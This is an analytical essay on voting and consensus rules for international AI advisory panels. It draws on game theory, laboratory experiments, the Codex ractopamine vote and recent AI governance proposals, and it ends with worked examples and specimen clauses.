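If seven votes out of ten are enough, a lone holdout cannot demand concessions in exchange for its vote. But seven governments could then adopt a format that saves each of them $1 million and costs each of the other three $10 million, a net loss of $23 million for the group. Full consensus would have let the three block it.

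How much a holdout can demand in return for its agreement depends on what the other members can do without it. Iran, North Korea and Syria could block the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference, which required consensus, but not in the General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote. On an expert panel, a holdout would usually ask for softer wording, or for a colleague not to object to some other paragraph.

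### Why advice becomes vaguer

Advice can lose precision even when a single adviser writes it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check the report but knows how far their interests differ.

Suppose an adviser knows a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely beforehand. A ministry wants its level of caution to equal the risk, while the adviser wants it to be five points above the risk. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the level it wants and the level the ministry chooses. If the ministry believed exact numbers, the adviser would report 45 when the risk was 40. The ministry would expect this and subtract five, so the adviser would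 add more, and soon the ministry could learn nothing from exact numbers.

Broad categories can survive because exaggerating by a whole category would overshoot what the adviser wants. In this example the adviser can credibly use at most three:

| Gap between adviser and ministry | Most detailed report the ministry can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact risk |
| 5 points | Low (0–13), medium (13–47) or high (47–100) |
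| 10 points | Low (0–30) or high (30–100) |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

For instance, when the risk is about 13, the adviser wants a caution level of 18. The ministry would choose about 7 after hearing "low" and 30 after hearing "medium", which are equally far from 18. The adviser prefers to say "low" when the risk is lower than this and "medium" when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

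The adviser and the ministry can do no better than communicate in these categories. They can always end up in a worse equilibrium, in which the adviser's words carry no information and the ministry ignores them. Participants in a laboratory version of the game behaved roughly as the model predicts. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as preferences diverged, although the match between the true state and the receiver's action changed only weakly from one level of conflict to the next.

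A panel's wording may therefore be vague because its members bargained a strong sentence down, or because they expected a suspicious recipient to discount anything more precise. A lower voting threshold would help with the first problem but not the second. Evidence that the recipient can check would help with the second, because the model's result depends on statements carrying no penalty and being impossible to verify.

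### Unanimity can increase mistakes

Requiring every member to vote yes can fail to protect against false alarms. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this can happen even among jurors who all want the correct verdict. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore vote to convict too, reasoning that if all the others do, they must have seen strong evidence.

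The same reasoning applies to three experts deciding whether to warn that a model is dangerous. The model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the experts consider a false warning as bad as a missed danger. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and they vote without discussing the results. A warning needs all three votes.

Consider an expert whose test found no danger. If the other two simply vote according to their tests, this expert's vote matters only when both of them found danger. Two positive tests and one negative make the probability of danger 70%, so the expert should vote to warn despite the negative result. But if everyone always did this, the votes would contain no information and the expert would have only the negative test to go on. The stable result lies in between. Let *s* be the probability that an expert with a negative test votes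 to warn. That expert is indifferent between the two votes when

0.3(0.7 + 0.3*s*)² = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*s*)².

The left side of the equation represents the case in which the model is dangerous, the expert's test missed the danger and both colleagues vote to warn. The right side represents the case in which the model is safe and both colleagues still vote to warn. The solution is *s* ≈ 0.31. With 11 experts, the exponent becomes 10 and *s* rises to about 0.81.

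| Rule and behaviour | False warnings, 3 experts | Missed dangers, 3 experts | False warnings, 11 experts | Missed dangers, 11 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 22% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own test | 3% | 66% | Almost 0% | 98% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 14% | 50% | 21% | 48% |

The false-warning rate is the share of safe models that draw a warning, and the missed-danger rate is the share of dangerous models that don't. Under a simple majority, a larger panel makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Under unanimity with strategic voting, a larger panel issues more false warnings, and a panel of 11 experts does worse on both measures than it would under a simple majority. Unanimity also does badly without strategic voting, because 11 experts who each followed their own test would miss nearly every dangerous model.

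This example leaves out discussion, which real panels have plenty of. It also concerns unanimity, but the reasoning applies to full consensus too, since a doubtful expert may stay silent for the same reason a juror votes to convict.

### Discussion helps, but not equally under every rule

If the three experts compared their tests before voting, they could follow the majority of the results. They share an aim, so none of them has a reason to lie, but some members of a panel with mixed interests might have one.

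*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) found that unanimity supports fully honest discussion only if everyone knows that all the members always want the same thing. Suppose one member would issue a warning if the chance of danger were at least 40%, and another only if it were at least 60%. Under unanimity, the second member has to be persuaded, and whatever persuades the second is more than enough for the first. The first member therefore has a reason to overstate the danger.

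A majority rule can weaken this temptation if members are unsure about each other's preferences. The first member does not know whether the deciding vote belongs to someone more cautious or less cautious than they are. Overstating the danger might win over a sceptic, but it might also push an already nervous majority into a warning that the first member would regret. In this model, members are fully honest only if they have some uncertainty about each other's preferences.

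That result is awkward for anyone who wants panel members to declare their interests, but it depends on members making claims that their colleagues cannot check. When members can produce verifiable evidence, both findings reverse. Unanimity then does better than any other rule, and uncertainty about preferences makes members share less information. An AI panel deals with both kinds of claim. Members can inspect a test log together, but they may have to rely on a company employee's account of what a developer plans to release next year. Declarations of interest are probably still worth having, because readers outside the panel need them too.

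Unanimity also looks better when members can keep collecting evidence. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that can vote or wait for more information at each step. More diverse preferences and stricter voting rules made its deliberations longer and its decisions more accurate. A simple majority was more vulnerable to impatient members than a supermajority. On a panel of 40, for example, 21 impatient members could end the inquiry under a simple majority, while a two-thirds rule would require 27.

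It is less clear whether stricter rules slow people down in practice. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) describes an experiment by Blinder and Morgan in which groups discussed a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem. The groups were not significantly slower under unanimity than under majority rule.

Gerardi and Yariv show that, once members can talk freely, every voting threshold short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. If 40 members discuss a text, settle on a decision and all vote for it, one member who changes sides turns a vote of 40 to 0 into 39 to 1, which doesn't alter the result under a simple majority, a 60% rule or a two-thirds rule. Members may still be tempted to mislead each other during the discussion, but that temptation depends on how their statements affect the group's choice, not on the threshold. Under unanimity, one defector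 can overturn the agreement, so fewer outcomes are possible.

The important property is that no single member has a veto. Rules that allow one or two objections both have this property. In this theory, going from no permitted objections to one therefore matters more than going from a limit of two to a two-thirds vote.

The choice of threshold still matters. Gerardi and Yariv prove that the same outcomes are possible under different thresholds, not that members will reach the same one. Their proof covers only members who change their votes one at a time, whereas 14 governments acting together can block a two-thirds vote on a panel of 40. The result is only fully convincing if no member is a "blind partisan" who prefers one answer whatever the evidence. American courts question potential jurors to remove such people, but nobody does the same for delegates who arrive with instructions to oppose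 a text.

### When an advisory vote conveys nothing

In all these voting models the vote decides the outcome, but an advisory body's vote only informs a recipient, who may want something different. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, studied this problem in companies, where management can reject a shareholder proposal even if most shareholders vote for it.

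"Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals" finds that a non-binding vote generally fails to convey shareholders' views when managers and shareholders want different things, while a binding vote always conveys some information. This is because, in a non-binding vote, managers choose how many votes they need before they act, and shareholders adjust their votes to that choice.

Five hypothetical advisers and a ministry show how this happens. The advisers vote on whether to recommend restricting an AI model. As before, the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each adviser has a private test that is 70% accurate. If the ministry could see all five results, it would conclude:

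| Tests that find danger | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 93% |
| 3 of 5 | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 30% |
| 1 of 5 | 7% |
| 0 of 5 | 1% |

The advisers would restrict the model if danger is more likely than not, which requires three positive tests. Suppose first that the ministry is slightly more reluctant and wants a probability of at least 60%. It would also act on three positive tests but not on two, so no possible set of results makes it disagree with the advisers. The advisers can therefore vote according to their tests, and the ministry can trust that three yes votes mean three positive tests.

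Suppose the ministry worries about losing investment and wants the probability of danger to be at least 90% before it imposes a restriction. It would then need four positive tests. An adviser with a negative test reasons that their vote matters only if exactly three of the other four advisers vote yes. Three of the five tests would then be positive, and the probability of danger would be 70%. At that probability the adviser wants a restriction, although the ministry does not. The adviser therefore votes yes, because a fourth yes vote would lead to a restriction.

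Every adviser with a negative test can reason in the same way. The ministry can work this out, so it expects five yes votes whatever the tests found and learns nothing from them. The probability stays at 50%, and the ministry does not restrict the model. This happens even when all five tests found danger and the ministry would have restricted the model if it had known.

The vote still fails if advisers are partly honest. Changing one test from negative to positive multiplies the odds of danger by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, and the ministry acts only at odds of at least nine to one. So whenever a single vote could make the ministry act, even an adviser with a negative test must put the odds above one to one, and will want it to act. This calculation does not depend on the number of advisers, so appointing 40 would not help.

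The vote can convey information if the two sides' standards are close enough for one adviser's evidence to move both sides from "leave it alone" to "restrict it". In this example, that requires the ministry's standard to be no higher than about 84%. More accurate tests would allow a wider gap between the standards, because each vote could then convey more evidence.

A binding vote would have removed the advisers' reason to exaggerate. If three yes votes out of five had imposed the restriction, each adviser could have voted according to their test. But the ministry would have lost the power to refuse, which is why most governments would not accept such a rule.

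Some companies also have an activist investor who can try to replace the managers. Levit and Malenko (2010) report in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, a summary written for a Harvard forum on corporate governance, that an activist makes shareholders' votes more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with theirs.

A plausible explanation is that such an activist makes exaggeration risky. If the activist is too eager to act, a shareholder with bad news about a proposal can no longer vote yes and trust the reluctant managers to hold it back. An AI panel might face similar pressures if a ministry were reluctant to restrict a model and a parliamentary group wanted to ban it permanently. Advisers who overstated their case to move the ministry might get a ban that most of them opposed. However, the comparison is too loose to justify appointing a hostile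 recipient.

Levit and Malenko also found that a non-binding vote can convey more information than a binding one, which could happen if the binding rule were badly chosen. Under a binding unanimity rule, the five advisers would have the same problem as the jurors. If the vote were non-binding, a ministry that shared their aims could see an honest vote of three to two and act on it.

The recipient is assumed to learn only from the votes, and this is the assumption that matters most for AI advice. Real advisers can publish their test results, and the ministry in the example would have acted if it had seen four positive ones. When interests diverge, the evidence behind a vote is therefore more useful to the recipient than the vote count. A panel could collect its members' test results before they know how the others will vote, and publish those results with the advice. Withholding the count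 would not solve the problem, because the recipient would still have no reason to believe an unsupported recommendation.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular vote conveys any information. The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees, but this does not show that it learned anything from their votes. The UN's AI Panel has a different problem because its report goes to 193 governments, only some of which share the panel members' concerns. Wording chosen to persuade the reluctant governments may mislead the others.

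### What people do in the laboratory

Experimental evidence for these models is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private information about which of two states was true. Groups needed either a majority or unanimity to "convict", and some held a straw poll before the real vote.

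Under unanimity with no straw poll, participants whose own information suggested innocence still voted to convict roughly a third to a half of the time. When that information is 70% accurate, theory predicts a rate of 31% in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. So people did vote strategically, but those in the larger groups did so less than predicted.

The groups made fewer false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicted Feddersen and Pesendorfer. For groups of six with 70% accurate information, their theory predicts false convictions in about 19% of innocent cases under unanimity and 7% under a majority of four. But under unanimity a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so a few people who made mistakes or stubbornly followed their own information would have been enough to keep false convictions down. An expert panel probably contains such people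 too.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, each with and without free discussion. It also varied whether members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion made the differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. People usually told the whole group what they knew, even when their interests conflicted.

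This is encouraging for panels that meet and talk. But the participants could talk without paying, while talking takes up the limited time of a part-time panel's members. When participants have to pay to send messages, the differences between the rules return, because people keep communicating at a high rate only if the group needs unanimity. Adding an expert increases communication but does not necessarily improve the decision.

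Honesty may also depend on who is talking. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which everyone knew that members had different preferences, and each could send one message before the vote. Most participants told the truth and then voted with the majority of the reported information. The more sophisticated ones consistently lied and voted to serve their own interests. Delegates who negotiate for a living are more likely to resemble the sophisticated participants, so the high honesty in these experiments is better evidence about scientists than about diplomats or lobbyists.

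Participants in these experiments had no government to answer to, and they couldn't hold out for months or trade a vote on one subject for a vote on another. The experiments are useful for judging whether discussion makes people share information, but a drafter can't use them to predict what happens when a member would rather have no decision.

### Codex and ractopamine: 69 to 67

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly, had that problem for several years. Its member governments agree on voluntary food standards, but WTO rules presume that a national food-safety measure is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country with a stricter measure may have to justify it scientifically, so the standards can matter a great deal to exporters.

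Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. A committee of independent experts had assessed it and recommended limits on residues in meat, including ten micrograms per kilogram of muscle. The United States, Brazil, Canada and other exporters wanted Codex to adopt the limits, which would make it harder for importers to refuse their meat. Opponents, including the EU, China and Russia, disputed whether the evidence showed that the additive was safe enough, and China pointed out that its people eat more of the organs in which residues collect. The EU had also long banned growth promoters of this type, with support from consumers and farmers.

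Opponents could accept delay because their bans were easier to defend without a standard. Codex tries to reach consensus, but it can decide by a majority of the votes cast. In July 2012 it adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

The vote produced a valid standard but did not settle the dispute. The EU and China kept their bans. Russia began demanding proof that imported meat was free of ractopamine, and by February 2013 it had shut out American beef and pork. The standard may have helped in Taiwan, where the legislature allowed residues in beef later in July 2012 after a long quarrel with Washington. Seven years later the American meat companies Tyson and JBS stopped accepting pigs raised on ractopamine, even though Codex had declared such meat safe, largely so they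 could sell pork to China.

The narrow margin let any government that rejected the ractopamine limits easily answer that almost half of those voting agreed with it. The margin did not cause the bans, which were older than the vote. The EU had also kept its ban on hormones in beef after Codex approved limits for them in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, and even after it lost a WTO case and faced trade retaliation.

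Under a two-thirds rule, the standard would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against, and it would have fallen 22 short. That would have suited the importers, who might then have treated every future expert finding as something they could block. The better lesson for an AI body is to keep expert findings, such as a safe level of residue, out of government votes altogether.

### Protecting groups without giving everyone a veto

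Codex counted all governments together, although the main division was between those that wanted to sell the meat and those that did not want to buy it. An AI body could count its interest groups separately. Suppose a body that recommends policy has 40 representatives: eight from frontier developers, eight from states that host such developers, 16 from other states and eight from civil society. It considers two texts.

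The first text would have developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. It gets 30 votes, from two developers, five host states, 15 other states and all eight civil-society members. The second text would let each developer choose who tests its models. It gets 27 votes, from all the developers, all the host states and 11 other states. No civil-society member supports it.

| Rule | 72-hour reports | Developers choose their testers |
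|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all members | Passes | Passes |
| Concurrent majority of all four groups | Fails, because only two of eight developers agree | Fails, because civil society is opposed |
| Two thirds, unless at least seven eighths of a group object | Passes | Fails, because all of civil society objects |

Under the ordinary two-thirds rule, the other groups can adopt a text without civil society's support if they agree. A concurrent majority, which requires a majority in every group, lets civil society block such a text, but it also lets developers block rules for their own conduct. A group of eight needs five votes for a majority, so four members, a tenth of the whole body, can stop a text by voting no or abstaining. The GNSO's two houses are a milder version because only two groups have to agree.

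Under the third rule, a text is blocked only if almost a whole group objects, which is similar to how ISO's definition of consensus treats opposition from important interests. A developer that wants to block the reporting rule would have to persuade six of the other seven to object, and some of them may already report incidents quickly and want their rivals to do the same. The exact share matters because at three quarters, the six developers who oppose the first text could block it.

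All the group rules depend on who belongs to which group, and members will try to exploit this:

- **Frontier developers** can coordinate through a trade association and object to everything together. They can also pay for a seat elsewhere, by funding a civil-society organisation that later votes with them.
- **States that host developers** may be very few. If only two states qualify and their group has just two seats, a concurrent majority needs both votes, so each state has a veto.
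- **States without developers** are numerous and have little in common. A host state may win over enough of them by offering cheap computing power or access to its models, without changing its position on the text.
- **Civil-society organisations** may disagree about whom they represent. A well-funded group from one rich country can take a seat that was meant to bring in people affected by AI elsewhere.

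The founding text should therefore fix the groups, assign each member to only one and require members to disclose major funding. Someone outside the groups should decide disputed cases. A body could also require a blocking group to publish a joint explanation and propose wording it would accept. A determined group could still block, but eight organisations would find it harder to agree on a bad reason than to vote no separately.

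Balanced seats offer protection without separate counts. If no group on a body of 40 has more than 13 seats, none can block a two-thirds vote alone. In the example, the 16 states without developers exceed that limit, so they would have an unintended veto if they voted together. Balance may also make advice more convincing, as Votruba and Kwan's second experiment suggested. But interests with equal seats do not necessarily have equal evidence for their claims. For example, it would be absurd to balance a discussion about a company's product by giving the company half the seats.

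Recusal is a better remedy than a group veto for conflicts of interest over findings. A developer's employee should not vote on whether that developer's safeguard works. An employee of its closest rival also has a conflict, since the rival may profit from a harsh finding. A rule that excludes only the developer's employees would leave that conflict in place.

Excluding everyone with an interest could leave the panel with no first-hand knowledge of frontier laboratories. Velasco and colleagues want scientific panels to draw on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. The simplest way to do both is to let recused members submit evidence and answer questions, then have them leave before the others settle the wording.

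Recusal can also be abused. Opponents of a finding can accuse its strongest supporters of bias, and a broad enough definition of interest would disqualify nearly everyone. A state with a developer wants it to prosper, a state without one may want to slow it down, and an advocacy group's donors may expect a certain answer. The rule should cover direct and specific interests, such as employment by the company concerned, shares in it, research funding from it or a current legal dispute with it. Members should declare these before the panel assigns the topic, when nobody knows what the draft will conclude or whose votes it will need to pass.

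## A complete rule set for an AI panel, tested with numbers

Rules that work well separately can conflict when one body uses them together. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* is the fullest published attempt to combine them for an AI panel. Morse, Trager and Lall wrote it at the University of Oxford in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN Panel's founding resolution.

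### The Oxford design

Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would report every six months and write extra reports on urgent topics. An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 scientists would combine their work into an annual report. An Advisory Council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would then vote on it.

| Decision | Who decides | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
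| Publish a preliminary working-group report | The working group | Consensus |
| Approve the final version of that report | Expert Committee | Two thirds |
| Adopt the experts' text of the annual report | Expert Committee | Consensus |
| Approve the annual report | Advisory Council | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds |
| Change its wording | Advisory Council | Two thirds for each amendment |
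| Add a state's dissent note | Any state on the Council | None |
| Add a dissent note from industry or civil society | A separate council for each | Unanimity |

Morse and colleagues wanted independent scientists to write the report and governments to take it seriously. The Expert Committee would therefore exclude anyone who works for a government or a company, as well as consultants who earn significant sums from either. Governments would get a vote because their support should bring the report more publicity and more influence on policy.

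They chose two thirds over the IPCC's consensus rule mainly for speed, since the panel would have to write and approve a report every year. They also expected AI to raise a broader range of issues than a traditional scientific panel handles, and noted that the UN General Assembly requires two thirds for its most important questions. The dissent notes resemble treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while rejecting a particular paragraph.

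The experts would follow a norm of including "all credible positions", which should make consensus easier because a dissenter can ask for a paragraph on their view instead of blocking the report. But somebody has to decide which positions are credible. If one expert on a committee of 20 insists on including a view that the other 19 consider baseless, the consensus rule lets that expert hold up the report before any state sees it.

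The proposal gives no reason for requiring unanimity from the industry and civil-society councils. The requirement would stop a single company from using the report to advertise its complaints. A note that large developers, small firms and AI users all supported would also be worth reading. But any member of the industry council could block a note that all the others wanted, whereas a government that agreed with a developer could add a footnote on its own.

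### When 14 states refuse

If all 40 states vote, approving or amending the annual report takes 27 votes, so 14 states can block either. Suppose 26 states want to approve the experts' text and 14 refuse because of a paragraph on dangerous capabilities. Approval fails by one vote. The 14 cannot soften the paragraph either, because they would need 13 of the other 26 to vote with them.

Morse and colleagues call the experts' text the "default for adoption", which could mean two things. The text may stand unless 27 states change it, in which case the report would come out but the approval vote would seem to have no purpose. Or the Council may merely start from the experts' text, in which case there is no annual report until somebody concedes. The proposal does not specify which is meant. Its emphasis on publishing quickly fits the first meaning better, but requiring a two-thirds vote for approval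 fits the second.

Under the second meaning, the 14 states would have strong bargaining power. The panel is supposed to publish its report in time for the Global Dialogue, and a delay of a few weeks could make it too late. The 26 might agree to weaken the paragraph to get the rest published. The working groups' reports would limit the damage, since the public could already read them without the Council's approval.

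Adding one sentence to the rules would fix the problem, saying that if the Council has not approved a text within 30 days, the experts publish their own version with the Council's vote and any dissent notes. Some governments might object that this reduces their approval to a comment, but it is better to settle that objection before the first report than during a deadlock.

The Council would also approve the Secretary-General's list of experts, apparently by the same two-thirds rule. Fourteen states could therefore keep the Expert Committee from forming, and no default would apply in this case.

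The General Assembly founded the UN Panel without a council of this kind. No group of states can delay the Panel's reports, but none has endorsed them either.

### Proposals since the Oxford design

In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Its Council of member states takes decisions, so it is not an advisory panel, but it has a written voting rule. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two thirds of the members must be present and must first try to reach consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

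With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough if all 20 vote. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which would be only 65% of the votes.) By November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). That raises the quorum to 26, and 18 votes are enough if 26 members vote, which is still less than half the membership.

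The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The quorum would then be two, and one vote could pass a decision if the other state present abstained. An AI panel that fills its seats gradually would have the same problem unless its rules set a minimum number of votes.

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders called on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The signatures in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) come from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. dpa-AFX overstated this as 22 countries. The statement is open to more signatures, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier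 AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

The declaration does not propose a voting rule or specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the declaration at its launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports.

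Founders may want to offer each of those states a veto to encourage them to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists this as an advantage of unanimity: states join more readily because they run little risk of exploitation. However, unanimity slows decisions. Even a veto might not be enough for Washington, since a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the US rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

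Even a fairly modest text on AI can fall short of two thirds of the vote. In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft therefore won 58% of the 136 votes cast for or against, and two thirds of that total would have been 91 votes, 12 more than it received.

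Trager, one of the three Oxford authors, has since proposed a different kind of body, one that would set AI safety standards and certify the countries that meet them. The essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December and in Greek as Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. The G7 created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and Trager thinks governments could set up an AI equivalent within months. A paragraph that short would leave little room for a decision rule, so the founders would have to add one separately or risk the kind of quarrel that stalled the chemicals panel.

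### An invented case: 34 for, four against

In this invented case, a panel of 40 experts considers a finding that current tests cannot rule out dangerous hidden abilities in the most capable AI models. Thirty-four members support it, four formally object and two abstain. The panel advises a board of 16 directors, nine of whom want to reject the finding, which would mean the board does not rely on it.

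Under full consensus, the four objections block the finding. It passes easily under a two-thirds rule, which requires 27 votes if all 40 members are counted, or 26 if only the 38 who voted for or against are counted.

Near-consensus with a 10% ceiling is less straightforward, because the result depends on how the drafter words the ceiling:

| Wording of the ceiling | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
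| No more than 10% of all members object | 4 of 40 is 10% | Adopted |
| Fewer than 10% of all members object | 4 of 40 is 10% | Not adopted |
| No more than 10% of those voting for or against object | 4 of 38 is 10.5% | Not adopted |
| At least 90% of all members vote in favour | 34 of 40 is 85% | Not adopted |

People might casually call all four "90% agreement". The first wording is best for findings because members who know little about a subject can abstain without helping to block the text. The tables below use that wording.

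All 16 directors then attend the board's meeting and vote:

| Rule the panel used | Board needs more than half (9 votes) | Board needs 60% (10 votes) | Board needs two thirds (11 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | No finding to reject | No finding to reject | No finding to reject |
| No more than 10% object | Rejected | Stands | Stands |
| Two thirds in favour | Rejected | Stands | Stands |

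Under full consensus, the nine directors get what they want without a vote, so they do not have to explain themselves. The other two rules lead to the same results as each other, although near-consensus would have failed with one more objection.

If the board counts only the directors present, as ICANN does, one absence can change the result. If one of the seven directors who oppose rejection is ill, the nine who favor it make up exactly 60% of the remaining 15, and the board can reject the finding. Under a two-thirds threshold, three of the seven would have to be absent.

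The board's threshold must also match the panel's definition of consensus. ICANN's extra protection applies only to advice that nobody formally objected to. If the invented board copied that condition, the four objections would remove the protection, and nine votes would be enough to reject the finding. Founders who choose near-consensus for the panel therefore need to specify that the protection also covers near-consensus findings.

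As at ICANN, a failed vote to reject the advice does not oblige the board to act on it, so the nine directors could still refuse to pay for better tests.

### The same votes, with developers' employees objecting

Now suppose the panel has 24 university researchers, six members from government institutes, six from civil society and four who work for frontier developers. The vote is again 34 to four with two abstentions, both by university researchers. The table compares the results if the four objectors come one from each group and if all four work for frontier developers.

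| Rule | One objector from each group | All four objectors work for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| No more than 10% object | Adopted | Adopted |
| Two thirds in favour | Adopted | Adopted |
| Concurrent majority of all four groups | Adopted | Not adopted, because no developer's employee agrees |
| Full consensus, with developers' employees excluded | Not adopted, because three objections remain | Adopted, with 34 in favour and two abstentions |

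Here too, a concurrent majority lets a tenth of the panel block the text. Requiring nearly all of a group to object before it can block worked reasonably well for groups of eight. It does not help here, because four colleagues from one industry can easily all object, and some of them may work for the same company.

The group rule could instead require the panel to reconsider if every member of a group objects. The panel would have to wait two weeks, ask an outside reviewer to examine the group's evidence and then vote again under the ordinary rule. The developers' employees may well know things the others do not, such as the results of unpublished tests, and the delay would give them time to produce that evidence.

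Excluding the four has the opposite effect and turns a failed finding into one with full consensus. The report should then state that four members stood aside and that all four disagreed with the finding, because "adopted by consensus" would misrepresent the panel. Whether they should stand aside at all is also debatable, since the finding concerns the whole industry and not a particular employer. If the finding named one company that employed one of the four, only that member would clearly have to stand aside. The other three members' objections would still block the finding under full consensus, but not under a 10% ceiling.

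The board's thresholds do not change, but the nine directors would find it harder to justify rejecting the finding. If they cited the dissent as their reason, they would be relying on four people whose employers the finding could harm.

### Specimen clauses

These clauses are for a panel of 40 and a board of 16, but the percentages can apply to other sizes. "Eligible members" are all members except those who must stand aside.

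| Choice | Specimen clause |
|---|---|
| First rules | These rules apply from the first meeting. Two thirds of all members may amend them after 30 days' notice. |
| Findings | The panel adopts a finding if at least two thirds of eligible members support it and no more than 10% maintain a formal objection. |
| Recommendations | The panel adopts a recommendation if at least two thirds of eligible members support it. Members decide whether a question calls for a finding or a recommendation before anyone drafts an answer. |
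| Objections | An objector identifies the disputed sentence, gives reasons and proposes other wording. The drafters reply in writing within ten days. An objection counts only if the objector maintains it after the reply. |
| Dissent | Beside each finding, the report gives the number of members who supported it, objected, abstained or stood aside. Objectors may add up to 300 words, and the drafters may reply at the same length. |
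| Conflicts of interest | A member who works for, owns shares in or receives research funding from a company that a finding names may give evidence, but leaves before the others settle the wording. |
| Urgent warnings | The panel issues a warning if, within 72 hours, two thirds of eligible members confirm that they have read it and no more than 10% object. The warning lapses after 30 days unless members adopt it as a finding. |
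| The board and findings | The board may publish a reply to a finding but does not vote on it. |
| Rejecting recommendations | The board votes within 60 days and publishes the result and its reasons. A majority of all directors may reject a recommendation. |
| Recommendations to delay a model's release | The board votes within seven days. Rejection takes 60% of all directors. If fewer vote to reject, the board delays the release for 90 days. |
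| No decision | If the board misses a deadline, the panel publishes the recommendation and states that the board did not answer. |

The clause on findings combines two tests, as ISO's ballot does. The invented finding passes both, with 34 supporters and exactly four objections.

Founders are most likely to argue about the 10% figure. On a panel of 40, it takes five objectors to block a finding, so four colleagues from one industry cannot do it alone. A 5% ceiling would allow only two objections, so those four could block any finding they disliked. But a 10% ceiling makes it easier to overrule a few specialists, which is why the drafters must first answer their objections in writing.

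Under the clause on the board and findings, the nine directors in the invented case could publish their disagreement, but there would be no vote on the findings. They could still vote on recommendations. The stricter threshold applies only to a temporary delay, which is easier to undo than a release.

A panel without a board would leave out the clauses on votes to reject and would instead ask governments for written replies. If the founders want a council of states like the one in the Oxford design, they should add the 30-day fallback.

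### Signs that a rule is failing

A panel should keep its drafts so that someone can check whether its findings became vaguer between the first version and the last. If "the safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attacks" becomes "safeguards may sometimes fail" without new evidence, the members probably dropped the number to reach agreement. One such change means little, but if most findings about one subject change this way, the members should check who asked for the changes and consider allowing more objections.

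If four of the panel's 40 members objected at random, the chance that they would be the four employed by developers is one in 91,390, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation, even after a single vote. Shared interests could explain the pattern, but so could shared knowledge. One test is whether the four also object together when their employers have nothing at stake. Another is whether outside reviewers find their evidence convincing.

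Members who cannot overcome a bloc's objections may eventually move the work to another forum. The Indian Express reports that a UN expert group on cyber security deadlocked in 2016–17 over self-defence and humanitarian law. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups to continue the work, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 voluntary norms in 2021, so the split did not undo the earlier agreement, but it left governments with two sets of meetings to follow.

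A panel can miss a deadline because of a bad decision rule or because it has too few staff. It can tell the difference by recording when the drafters finished, when each objection arrived, when somebody answered it and when the members voted. If most of the delay comes between the last reply and the vote, the members are probably waiting for a holdout to agree, and hiring more drafters would not help.

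To expose unexplained rejections, the panel should keep a public list of its advice, with the recipient's vote, reasons and later actions. Unanswered advice should have its own category, because a board that never answers would otherwise appear to have rejected nothing. A phrase such as "after careful consideration" should not count as a reason.

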